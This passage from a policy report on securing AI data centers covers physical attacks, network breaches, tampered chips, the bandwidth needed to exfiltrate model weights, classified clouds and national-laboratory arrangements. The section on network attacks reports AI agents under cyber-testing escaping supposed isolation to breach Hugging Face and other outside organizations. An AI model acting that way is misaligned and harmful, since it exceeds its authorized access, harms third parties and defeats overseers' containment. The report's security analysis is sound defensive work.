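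Being next to a military site may have made some of these data centers more likely to be hit. The Sasovo data center is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defense industry, and it's unclear which one the drones were meant for, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that the AWS sites supported enemy military activity. That was doubtful because American rules normally keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department bases, according to Just Security researchers quoted by Georgia Tech. An enemy could make the same claim with much better reason about an Army-base data center that reserves part of its space for the military.

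A government host can offer legal powers that a private company lacks. Aviation law generally forbids companies to jam or shoot down drones without official permission, as Chris Stokel-Walker explains in *Scientific American*. The US military can disable drones that threaten some of its installations, though it's unclear whether a tenant's private building would count. Some newer drones don't use radio control, so jamming may not stop them. Experts who spoke to Axios for *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) thought American countermeasures were inadequate.

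Much of the protection has to be part of the building. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, a data center research group, suggests screens around generators and ventilation units, and nets to hinder aerial reconnaissance, Stokel-Walker reports. Ukraine is moving digital infrastructure underground. The United Arab Emirates is considering underground, blast-resistant and more dispersed buildings for its large AI project. Governments can also demand better protection without owning the land. In August, Vladimir Putin gave the Russian state the power to take over critical infrastructure that its owners protect poorly from drones.

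All of the 2026 strikes took place in countries at war or within range of the fighting, so the risk to a site in Kentucky is much lower today. That risk could change over a decades-long lease, and a guarded fence would offer little protection against a missile.

Copies kept elsewhere help more. MiroHost had reserved enough capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia that the strike affected only about one customer in 20. An AI developer could likewise save a training run by storing checkpoints at a second site, but every backup is another complete copy of the model that somebody has to guard against theft.

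### Attacks through the network

In July 2025, hackers breached the NNSA, the Energy Department agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. The agency was one of hundreds of victims of attacks that exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-management software. The department's press secretary said the attack began affecting the department on July 18, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been exploiting the flaw since at least July 7, Salem (2025) reported in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*.

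*Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) cites a person with knowledge of the matter who said the hackers are not known to have taken any classified or sensitive information. The agency's guards and fences made no difference to the hack, but it keeps its classified work on separate networks, so the incident is mild evidence in favor of isolating networks.

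A later breach may prove worse. In November 2026, sources told Reuters that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, which combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. One source said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, which administrators use to run the rest of the platform. It was not clear who the hackers were or whether they had taken any data, according to Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*.

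The discovery also left staff unable to update applications on Cloud One, just as companies were disclosing serious new software flaws. In 2023, the platform's leaders had claimed a "100% success rate" against intruders.

Outlook India's *US Air Force's Cloud One Breach Adds To Growing American Cybersecurity Crisis* reports that systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Treasury were also breached in the same period. A tenant that connected its cluster to the host's network would add the host's weaknesses to its own, though these breaches don't show that government networks are easier to break into than AI companies' networks.

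Attacks can also start inside the data center. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

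A fence can't stop an AI agent from escaping over a network. The operator has to make sure that a model under test has no route to outside systems, and someone has to check that it doesn't. A government landlord has its own reason to insist on this, because if a tenant's cluster shared any network with the weapons plant or laboratory next door, the host's computers could be among the first that an escaping agent reached.

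### Insiders and tampered hardware

Insiders already have badges, so protection against them has to come from the operator's own rules and isolated networks, both of which depend on people following procedure. In September 2025 the Energy Department opened an investigation into the processing of classified information on unapproved computers at a laboratory in Santa Barbara, California, that belongs to its Nevada nuclear sites (DOE's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025)). Opening an investigation doesn't establish that the contractor broke the rules. But if staff at a nuclear weapons agency can put classified information on the wrong computer, AI researchers under deadline pressure probably will too.

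A secured site is still exposed to hardware that was tampered with before delivery, because it comes through the front gate with the proper paperwork. Guards can search a truck for explosives, but they can't see changes to a chip's circuits or startup software. Testing a small sample of chips will probably miss the tampering if only a few are altered. Suppose a foreign service has altered 50 of the 500,000 accelerators in a gigawatt data center, and the operator tests a randomly chosen share *f* of them. The chance of missing every altered chip is about (1 − *f*)^50. Testing 1,000 chips would miss all 50 about nine times out of ten. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the operator would have to test about 29,000, assuming the test always recognizes an altered chip.

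A nearby national laboratory might have instruments and specialists that could help examine suspicious parts. This would be an advantage of some federal sites, but the published lease terms don't include this help.

### How fast a model can leave

An altered chip or a dishonest employee still has to get the weights out. If each weight (parameter) takes up two bytes, a common format, a model with a trillion of them occupies 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing the bits by the speed of the connection gives the time a complete copy needs to leave:

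- At 1 gigabit per second, about 4.4 hours.
- At 1 megabit per second, about 185 days.

The SL5 draft sets no speed limit for its outbound link, but the same arithmetic gives one. If a leak could go undetected for 30 days, the operator could allow about 6 megabits per second for this model, or about 1.5 megabits per second if a thief could compress the weights to half a byte each.

Such a tight limit is much harder to use at a data center that serves customers. If 100,000 people were each receiving 400 bytes of text per second, or about 70 words, the traffic would total 320 megabits per second. A thief who hid a copy of the weights in 1 percent of that traffic would need about 58 days to get it out. The operator would have to inspect the traffic carefully as well as limit its speed.

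The bandwidth limit also protects only the copy of the weights behind it. Suppose a developer trains a model behind a one-megabit link on federal land, then sends the weights to ten commercial data centers to sell access. A thief can target the data center with the weakest security, and if its link runs at a gigabit, copying the weights again takes 4.4 hours. Even if all ten had one-megabit links, a thief with access to all of them could copy a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in under 19 days.

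Guarding one site protects a model most while the model exists nowhere else, during training and before release. The benefit lasts longer if the developer uses the model only for its own research at that site. If the model is widely sold, the guarded training site soon becomes one of the less attractive places to steal it from.

### Algorithmic secrets and remote staff

Slowing the connection does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. A 10,000-word description of a training method takes up about 60 kilobytes and would cross the one-megabit link in half a second. Someone who has read it can also take that knowledge to another company. Guards at a data center in Ohio can't prevent either, and most people who know the secrets work in offices elsewhere.

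Those offices also create a way into the data center. If an engineer in San Francisco can log in to a cluster on federal land, an intruder who takes over the engineer's laptop can log in with the same permissions, without having to get past the fence around the cluster.

A developer could have the staff who need the most access work at the site. A government with thousands of spare acres can easily provide land for offices, but it can't make researchers want to live nearby, and many could find another job in San Francisco within weeks. The developer could instead let remote staff submit experiments and see only the results. An intruder with a stolen laptop then couldn't copy the weights directly, but could still run experiments and see the results.

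## Classified commercial clouds for intelligence and defense agencies

The Oak Ridge solicitation left tenants to vet their own staff and hire their own guards. But when the US government rents computing for classified work, it sets the rules for staff and buildings in the contract and can send its own people to test them. Intelligence agencies have bought computing from Amazon this way for more than a decade, and the Pentagon now buys it from four companies.

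### How a classified region works

A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area from which a company rents out computing and storage. A classified region offers many of the same services on separate machines in accredited buildings, and customers reach it over the government's own closed networks. Amazon has Top Secret regions, Secret regions and a region called GovCloud for sensitive unclassified work. The company keeps all of them physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*.

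The cloud company normally owns and runs the equipment. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), requires companies to work at their own facilities unless a contracting officer approves another location. Under the Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* (2023), the government doesn't supervise the company's employees, but it has a lot of control over who can do the work. The company needs a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. Its staff must generally be US citizens, and those who support Top Secret services need a background investigation that the government repeats about every six years. The Pentagon can also ask the company to remove anyone from the work, even someone with a valid clearance.

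The government can inspect the company's facilities, records and databases and question its staff. It can also send in red teams, hackers certified by the National Security Agency (NSA), to imitate attacks by foreign states. The Pentagon chooses when and where these tests happen, and the teams can pose as dishonest employees as well as outsiders.

These rights go much further than the Oak Ridge terms, which mostly let officials enter the property. They also avoid the main weakness of the draft SL5 standard, in which a company's own security chief certifies the building. A government can therefore get isolated, independently tested computing without owning the data center.

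Software is harder to isolate, because the company writes most of it for its commercial cloud. Each new release has to cross into the classified region, typically over a one-way link or on physical media after scanning, and cleared staff then install it. An attacker who corrupted the software on the commercial side could get it delivered to the classified region.

The CIA tried to deal with this in its first cloud contract by requiring the company to certify that its software was free of viruses. Amazon negotiated the clause down to cover only software it had developed itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contracts, faulted the CIA for this change in *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013) because the other bidders hadn't received the same concession. The GAO did not rule on whether the narrower clause was safe.

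### The contracts

| Customer | Award | Vendors | Maximum value | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, for the intelligence agencies | February 2013 | Amazon | $600 million for the first four years | Four years, with options for five more |
| CIA, for the intelligence agencies | November 2020 | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Undisclosed; "tens of billions" in earlier documents | 15 years |
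| NSA | February 2022, after a protest | Amazon | About $10 billion | 10 years |
| Pentagon (JWCC) | December 2022 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | $9 billion, shared | Three years, with options for two more |
| Pentagon (successor to JWCC) | Bids due October 2026 | Large cloud providers | $21.6 billion | Five years, with an option for five more |

The CIA's 2013 contract required Amazon to install a copy of its public cloud on government premises, modified where necessary, and operate it there. This was a departure for Amazon, whose executives had argued that private clouds weren't real cloud services, according to *CIA faulted for choosing Amazon over IBM on cloud contract* (2013). News reports usually give the contract's value as $600 million, but that was the maximum for the first four years.

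IBM protested the award, and the GAO upheld two of its complaints, one about how the CIA compared prices and the other about the virus clause. Amazon then sued to stop the CIA from reopening the competition. In *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims found reopening unnecessary because IBM had no chance of winning.

The CIA chose several vendors for the successor contract but would not confirm which ones or how many. Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal* reports that Microsoft and Google confirmed their own awards. According to press reports, five companies compete for individual orders from 17 intelligence agencies.

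The NSA stayed with one vendor. Microsoft protested when the agency chose Amazon, and the GAO sustained the protest on October 29, 2021. The NSA reevaluated the bids and chose Amazon again, according to Washington Technology's *NSA re-awards secret $10 billion contract to Amazon* (2022).

The Pentagon also began with a single vendor. It awarded Microsoft a $10 billion contract in 2019 but canceled it in July 2021 after years of disputes with rival companies, as Nix and Capaccio (2021) reported in *Pentagon discards $10 billion cloud deal awarded to Microsoft*. JWCC replaced it with four contracts under a shared ceiling. Amazon's contract, the Department of Defense's *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022), lists the full $9 billion as its award amount, although Amazon shares that ceiling with the other three vendors.

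The Pentagon guaranteed each company only $100,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon to Build Pentagon Cloud*. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) reports that it had legally committed about $1 billion across all four by September 2026. An official had earlier told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had awarded more than $3 billion in orders. The two figures are compatible if the larger one includes later years that the Pentagon hasn't funded yet. Either way, the contract ceilings are a poor guide to how much classified computing the government buys.

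### How far competition limits dependence

With several vendors, the government can buy from another if one raises its prices, falls behind or refuses a job. In June 2026 the Department of the Navy announced orders with all four JWCC companies, citing competitive pricing and less risk from depending on a single provider. The JWCC contract also lets the government stop paying for a service immediately at no extra cost, while a ground lease is much harder to leave.

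But the government still depends heavily on Amazon, which accounts for 55 percent of the $1 billion obligated under JWCC. Microsoft accounts for 28 percent, and Google and Oracle share the rest. The Air Force also gave Amazon a $581.3 million contract for its Cloud One platform without competition, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AWS Lands $581M Air Force Contract for Cloud One Support*. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) reported that Amazon was still the only cloud infrastructure company with all the necessary security classifications when the CIA awarded the successor contract in 2020, seven years after the first one.

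An agency that has built its software around one company's cloud has to rewrite some of that software to move to another. JWCC doesn't cover the cost of migration, so the agency would need another contract to pay for it. Competition therefore probably gives the government more leverage on new projects than on existing ones.

Besides renting cloud capacity, the Pentagon is investing in its own data centers. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which also runs JWCC, awarded a $931 million agreement to modernize its data centers, and the Pentagon has requested another $30 billion for hyperscale data centers.

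### Frontier models on classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon selected Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). At first, few of their models were available for classified work. Anthropic's Claude was one, mostly through Palantir's military data platform, Maven, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

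On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon. It later added Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, for Secret data, and Impact Level 7. The Pentagon uses the Level 7 label for Top Secret networks, although its published cloud standard stops at Level 6. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) notes that the list did not include Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

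Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the computing as well as some of the software, so the Pentagon could run the models in existing secure clouds without a new data center for each AI developer. Google's agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", according to The Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*. The full terms of such deals are rarely public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) relied on records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

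In May 2026, for example, the Pentagon ordered a system on a Top Secret network that could take in text and images and answer questions with citations to the source documents (Govly's *Award for Secure Knowledge Augmentation System (JWCC) for DISA PL8*, 2026). The work involves running a finished model on the government's files, not training a new one.

The Pentagon has also had to replace a model already in use. By September 10, it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to other companies', and it expected to finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, calling it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". The move was unfinished more than four months after the May agreements, even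 with eight other suppliers signed up. It was probably easier than leaving a cloud provider, since the agencies could keep their data where it was.

### What lags behind, and what it costs

Government users often get fewer AI models and features than commercial customers. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work, had 1.3 million users after five months, but ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there only on August 31, 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. One anonymous official estimated to Vincent that with Claude at home they could finish in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official couldn't connect GenAI.mil to other software, build agents with it or use it in their email. This is one person's account, and it concerns an unclassified system.

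Classified networks have the same problems, and moving anything into them is more difficult. The models themselves may not lag by much, since a company can transfer the weights as a single large file, and Michael said that Maven users had already seen newer versions of ChatGPT. The tools around a model are harder to move. An agent on an isolated network can't search the web or call outside services, so someone has to build substitutes inside the network.

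Nobody appears to have published how much more a Top Secret server costs than an ordinary one. Amazon's JWCC contract refers to a price catalog that includes "Discounts, Premiums, and Fees", so the Pentagon expected to pay extra for something. The bids in the CIA's 2013 competition don't show the premium for secrecy, because Amazon and IBM were both bidding for classified work. The CIA evaluated Amazon's bid at $148 million and IBM's at $93.9 million, and judged Amazon's better technology to be worth the difference of about 58 percent.

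There is good reason to expect a premium, because only a few agencies can use a server in a Top Secret region, while Amazon can sell idle commercial servers to millions of other customers. Under JWCC the government pays only for what it uses, so Amazon has to recover the cost of idle machines through its prices.

### Scale, and where the weights are

The Pentagon has obligated $1 billion under JWCC for everything from file storage to AI, which is about one percent of the planned investment at Paducah. The intelligence agencies' spending is secret, but nothing public suggests that anyone has trained a frontier model in a classified region.

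In late 2025 Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, with construction starting in 2026 (Amazon). At two kilowatts per accelerator, that would power about 650,000 accelerators, more than the planned data center at Savannah River would hold. Agencies would get tools to train, customize and run models, according to ITPro's *AWS pledges $50 billion to expand AI and HPC infrastructure*.

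Amazon would divide this capacity among its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions, and does not appear to have announced how much each would get. The three run on separate networks, so an agency could use only part of the total to train a single model. Amazon is also counting on future demand. The investment's upper limit is nearly 90 times the $564 million that the Pentagon has obligated to Amazon under JWCC, though the CIA, the NSA and civilian agencies are customers too.

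A larger classified cloud wouldn't protect the developer's main copy of a model. OpenAI or Google trains a model in its own data centers and sends a copy of the weights into the classified region, while the original and the copies that serve commercial customers stay outside. The classified region protects the government's documents and officials' questions about them, which is what the agencies are paying for. Some of the models don't have secret weights. Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon centers on its Nemotron models, which are open for others to inspect and modify.

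A model that an agency customizes with classified documents might repeat parts of them to anyone who ran it, so the agency would probably have to treat the new weights as classified and keep every copy inside the classified cloud.

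## Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories as a model

At a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the state owns the machines and much of what the contractor's staff produce, whereas in a classified cloud the company owns the machines and the government sets the rules. The United States has designed nuclear weapons at laboratories of this kind since 1943, which makes them an obvious template for anyone who wants the state to hold the most powerful AI models.

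### How the contract works

The University of California ran Los Alamos National Laboratory for the government from 1943 to 2006. A company led by the university and the engineering firm Bechtel then ran it until 2018, when Triad National Security took over. Triad works under a management and operating contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

Triad spends public money on salaries, equipment and subcontractors, within a budget set by Congress. The government covers every cost that its rules allow, rather than paying a quoted price. Triad also earns a fee, part of which depends on an annual grade from the NNSA. The fee is roughly one or two percent of a budget of about $5 billion a year.

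A contractor paid this way can't raise its profit by skimping on guards or alarms, because the government reimburses those costs. An AI company pays for its own security and loses time to competitors while building it. Security at a laboratory still competes with research for the same budget, however. The contractor also gains little by finishing a project early, and its managers have much more to lose from a scandal, so they tend to be cautious.

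The contract lasts five years, with options for up to five more, so Triad can stay until late 2028 at most without a new contract. The NNSA can penalize poor performance before then. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground repository, and the agency withheld about 90 percent of the previous contractor's fee for that year. It later opened the contract to competition.

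When Triad took over, most of the staff kept their jobs and changed employers, so the government replaced the management without losing the people who knew how to do the work. Doing this with an AI company would be much harder, because its researchers are paid largely in its shares and many would leave with the founders.

The contract also requires the operator to follow the Energy Department's security directives. The department decides who gets a clearance, sends inspectors from outside the laboratory and can fine the contractor for mishandling classified information. Even with these powers in place, some security cameras weren't working when intruders broke into Y-12, another plant run by contractors.

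If someone sues the contractor over its work, the government generally pays the contractor's legal costs and damages unless senior managers acted in bad faith. Under a separate law, the Price-Anderson Act, the government promises to compensate the public for nuclear accidents up to a set limit. The act wouldn't cover harm from an AI model, so a company asked to run a frontier AI laboratory for the state would probably want Congress to pass a similar law.

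Ownership of a laboratory's results depends on their type. A nonprofit operator can usually patent what its staff invent and license it to companies, while the government keeps a free license for its own use. The government normally owns weapons inventions, as well as most of the data and software that the staff produce under the contract. Model weights would probably count as data or software, so the government would in most cases own a model trained at Los Alamos with public money.

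### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Owning the computer doesn't give the government ownership of a model that someone else trained. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed with the national laboratories to work with Microsoft to install o1 or a similar reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) would share it.

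Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network, and by late August the computer was running OpenAI's o3. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security work on a government computer of this kind. The laboratory planned to use Venado to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April, four months before the laboratory made its announcement. That is a short lag for a classified system, but OpenAI had already released o3's successor, GPT-5, by then.

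The government had a copy of a commercial model's weights on its own machine, on a closed network the company could not reach. As with a classified cloud, this arrangement protected only that copy. OpenAI kept a role through staff with security clearances, who would review proposed uses and advise on safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

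Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each combining an ordinary processor with an accelerator. That is plenty for answering scientists' questions and running simulations, but it is a small fraction of what a frontier training run needs.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched a larger program in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which compares the effort in "urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The order puts the Energy Department in charge of a shared platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and the government's scientific data. Researchers will use the platform to train models for specific scientific fields and to build AI agents that run experiments.

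The order gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one national challenge. The department has since unveiled the platform. The order also requires strict vetting of outside users and clear policies on trade secrets and on who owns inventions, including those from experiments that AI directs. It provides no money, so everything in it depends on funding from Congress.

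*The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports that the program had 297 research projects at 369 institutions by the first anniversary. A $293 million funding round had drawn more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories lead 13 of the projects, in fields such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Another project, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, aims to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours.

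These figures measure activity, and it is too early to judge whether the program will meet its aim of doubling the productivity of American science within a decade. The projects also have little to do with training a general-purpose model that could compete with OpenAI's or Google's.

Companies have promised the Genesis Mission $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help rather than cash. Microsoft's contribution is worth $60 million, of which $40 million is credit for its own cloud and AI services, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the program, has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

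### New supercomputers at the laboratories

The laboratories are also getting machines designed for AI. The table lists the main ones, with Venado for comparison.

| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | Main suppliers | Date | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 | Nvidia, HPE | Running since 2024 | Government |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 | AMD, HPE, Oracle | Opened in November 2026 | Government and AMD |
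| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 | Nvidia, Oracle | Expected in 2026 | Public-private partnership |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 | Nvidia, Oracle | No firm date apparent | Public-private partnership |
| Mission | Los Alamos | No public figure apparent | Nvidia, HPE | 2027 | Government, apparently |
| Vision | Los Alamos | No public figure apparent | Nvidia, HPE | 2028 | Government, apparently |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | No public figure apparent | AMD, HPE | 2028 | Government and private partners |

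Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) announced Lux and Discovery together, and AMD (2025) put their combined cost at $1 billion, paid with public and private money. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reports that Lux uses AMD's MI355X accelerators and that AMD helped pay for it. In return, AMD gets about half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one server running for one hour), and the Genesis Mission gets the rest, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. It isn't clear who holds legal title to the hardware.

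Lux differs considerably from the Los Alamos model. A contractor, UT-Battelle, runs the surrounding laboratory for the government, but a chip company controls half of Lux's computing time.

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has the largest plan. In October 2025 it announced two new machines, Solstice and Equinox, with Nvidia and Oracle. Argonne's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes Solstice as the biggest AI supercomputer in the department's laboratories. TechInformed reported that Equinox would arrive in 2026, but it had apparently not opened by late November, when the department was still calling Lux its first AI supercomputer under the Genesis Mission.

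In July 2026, Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build and use a center with 100,000 accelerators on its grounds. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Nvidia had agreed to supply the chips and that the first phase alone would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months. The size, site and supplier all match Solstice, so this is probably the same project, still looking for investors nine months after it was announced.

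At two kilowatts each, 100,000 accelerators would draw about 200 megawatts. The first phase of the Portsmouth campus, due in 2028, would hold four times as many, and Paducah six times as many. Lux has about 4,000, roughly one percent of the number in Portsmouth's first phase. El Capitan, the classified machine at Lawrence Livermore that ranks second on the Top500 list of supercomputers, draws only about 30 megawatts.

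### The case for training frontier models this way

A laboratory like Los Alamos could put all of an AI developer's sensitive work under one security authority. The same rules would cover the researchers, their offices, their code and the computers, and the agency that writes the rules could inspect the results.

The government would also vet staff, as it already does for thousands of people at Los Alamos. This would shrink the talent pool, because most foreign researchers couldn't get a clearance.

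The state would also control the weights. Officials, rather than a company with investors to repay, would decide whether to release a model, who could use it and when to stop a training run. Whether this is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the officials.

### The case against

The strongest objection is the lack of funding. Gil told FedScoop that the Genesis Mission is "limited by funding". FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and that both chambers rejected the request. In November, Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. At the time, the department was operating under a stopgap measure, due to expire on December 11, that held spending at the previous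 year's level. Agencies generally can't start new programs under stopgap measures.

Brookfield's plans for Paducah imply about $117,000 of equipment per accelerator. At that price, 100,000 accelerators would cost nearly $12 billion, or about 25 years of funding at the Senate's proposed level. The ten national laboratories that the department's Office of Science oversees have a combined operating budget of $9.8 billion a year, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission*. These figures help explain why Argonne sought private investors.

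Procurement is slower too, although Lux shows that the department can move faster. Oak Ridge announced Lux in late October 2025 and opened it to users about 13 months later. It uses chips that AMD was already selling, and AMD took half the computing time as part of the deal. Discovery, announced on the same day, isn't due until 2028.

Frontier developers buy new accelerators nearly every year to keep up. The laboratories usually keep a supercomputer for five years or more, because they have to justify each purchase to Congress and scientists spend years adapting their software to a machine. A hundred thousand Blackwell chips would have been impressive in 2025, but if Argonne's center opens with them in 2028, it will be a generation or more behind. Los Alamos already expects its new machines to run on Nvidia's later Vera Rubin platform, according to NNSA (2026).

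The laboratories have also lost some of their influence over chipmakers. Sandia needs chips that handle very large and very small numbers precisely, to simulate how nuclear weapons behave. Nvidia and AMD increasingly design for AI, which doesn't need that precision. Steve Monk, who manages Sandia's supercomputing team, called the outlook "a bit stressful" in Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026), and Sandia is testing chips from an Israeli startup. The shift wouldn't hurt AI training, which uses the chips these companies prefer to make. But the laboratories would compete for scarce accelerators against customers who order far more of them.

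Pay is a smaller problem than at an ordinary federal agency, because the staff work for the contractor and aren't on civil service scales. But the department reviews what the contractor pays, and federal law caps how much of one person's salary the government will reimburse. The cap was somewhat under $700,000 a year in 2025, with narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. The best-paid AI researchers earn many times that, mostly in shares, which a laboratory can't offer.

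OpenAI would have little reason to train its main product at a laboratory if the government ended up owning the weights. A separate agreement could let the company keep them. Genesis teams typically keep their inventions and give the government rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. But the company would then copy the weights to commercial data centers to sell access, ending public control of the model. A laboratory couldn't easily sell access itself, because federal rules bar it from using its privileged position to compete with private companies.

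Most of these objections concern what Congress will fund and what an AI company will give up, and a sufficiently frightened government could change both. The Manhattan Project used the same kind of contract and had ample money and talent. As things stand, the arrangement suits a government that wants to train models for its own secret use and is content to be some way behind the companies, but it is poorly suited to commercial frontier training.

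### Mixed arrangements

Several proposals would keep part of the laboratory's security and use private money to pay for the scale. Under Argonne's plan, for example, private investors would finance a machine on laboratory land, and universities, medical centers and companies could pay for capacity or reserve it. The security would have to cover all those outside users, so a strictly isolated network seems unlikely.

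At Fort Bliss, Army officials and Carlyle have proposed putting a more secure military section inside a mostly commercial data center. The government would get the campus's power and cooling without building its own power plant. The military section could hold government data or a copy of a finished model, and it could be based on RAND's design for a small SL5 facility that only runs models.

To protect a training run, the enclave would have to contain all the accelerators used for it, and accelerators account for most of a modern data center's power use and cost. A company could still own the land, the power plant and the cooling, while a government contractor controlled the rooms with the chips and vetted everyone who entered them. The Institute for Progress's proposal to trade faster permits for security commitments is less intrusive, because developers would keep running everything themselves.

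An AI company could also operate a government laboratory directly. AT&T, then the country's telephone monopoly, managed Sandia from 1949 to 1993 without taking a fee while it carried on with its commercial business. An AI developer could run a closed laboratory for the government on similar terms and sell its ordinary models from elsewhere. However, AT&T had no commercial business in nuclear weapons, whereas an AI developer's commercial researchers would be working on nearly the same problems as its secret ones. The government would have to decide which ideas could pass between them.

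## The control a government gains by hosting a developer's compute

An AI company that trained its models at a government laboratory would expect officials to have a say in its work. A company that only leases government land is formally an ordinary tenant. But it will have spent billions of dollars on buildings it can't move, and the government, as its landlord, can also regulate it and choose whether to buy from it.

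### What officials could do

| Lever | How officials could use it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Ending or not renewing the lease | Threaten the whole campus to win a concession | The terms of the lease, and the cost to the government of an empty site |
| Power and permits | Delay a new turbine, power line or parcel of land | Utilities and state agencies control many approvals, and courts can overturn a delay |
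| Clearances and site access | Refuse badges to particular engineers or suppliers | Little effect where the tenant has its own gate, as at Oak Ridge |
| Investor approval | Object to a shareholder or lender when the company needs money | The company may find money elsewhere |
| Priority use of compute | Take over part of the cluster in an emergency | The published lease terms don't include it |
| Inspection | Learn what goes on at the site and look for violations | Entry rights cover the building, not the software |

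Ending a lease is drastic, so officials would probably rely more on their control over expansion. At Portsmouth, for example, the Energy Department could withhold the next batch of land until SB Energy agreed to new terms, without disrupting the buildings already running. The campus also includes private land, which would limit the effect of withholding federal land.

Permits can give a government similar leverage. The U.S. Army says the Army Corps of Engineers negotiates the leases at Fort Bliss and Dugway and also advises on the environmental review. If a tenant had a dispute with one office, the other could slow its work. In August 2025 the Interior Department cited national security and stopped work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm that was on a federal lease and about 80 percent complete. A judge let construction resume a month later, but the developer had to pay for the delay,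 and a company with less cash might have made a deal with the government instead.

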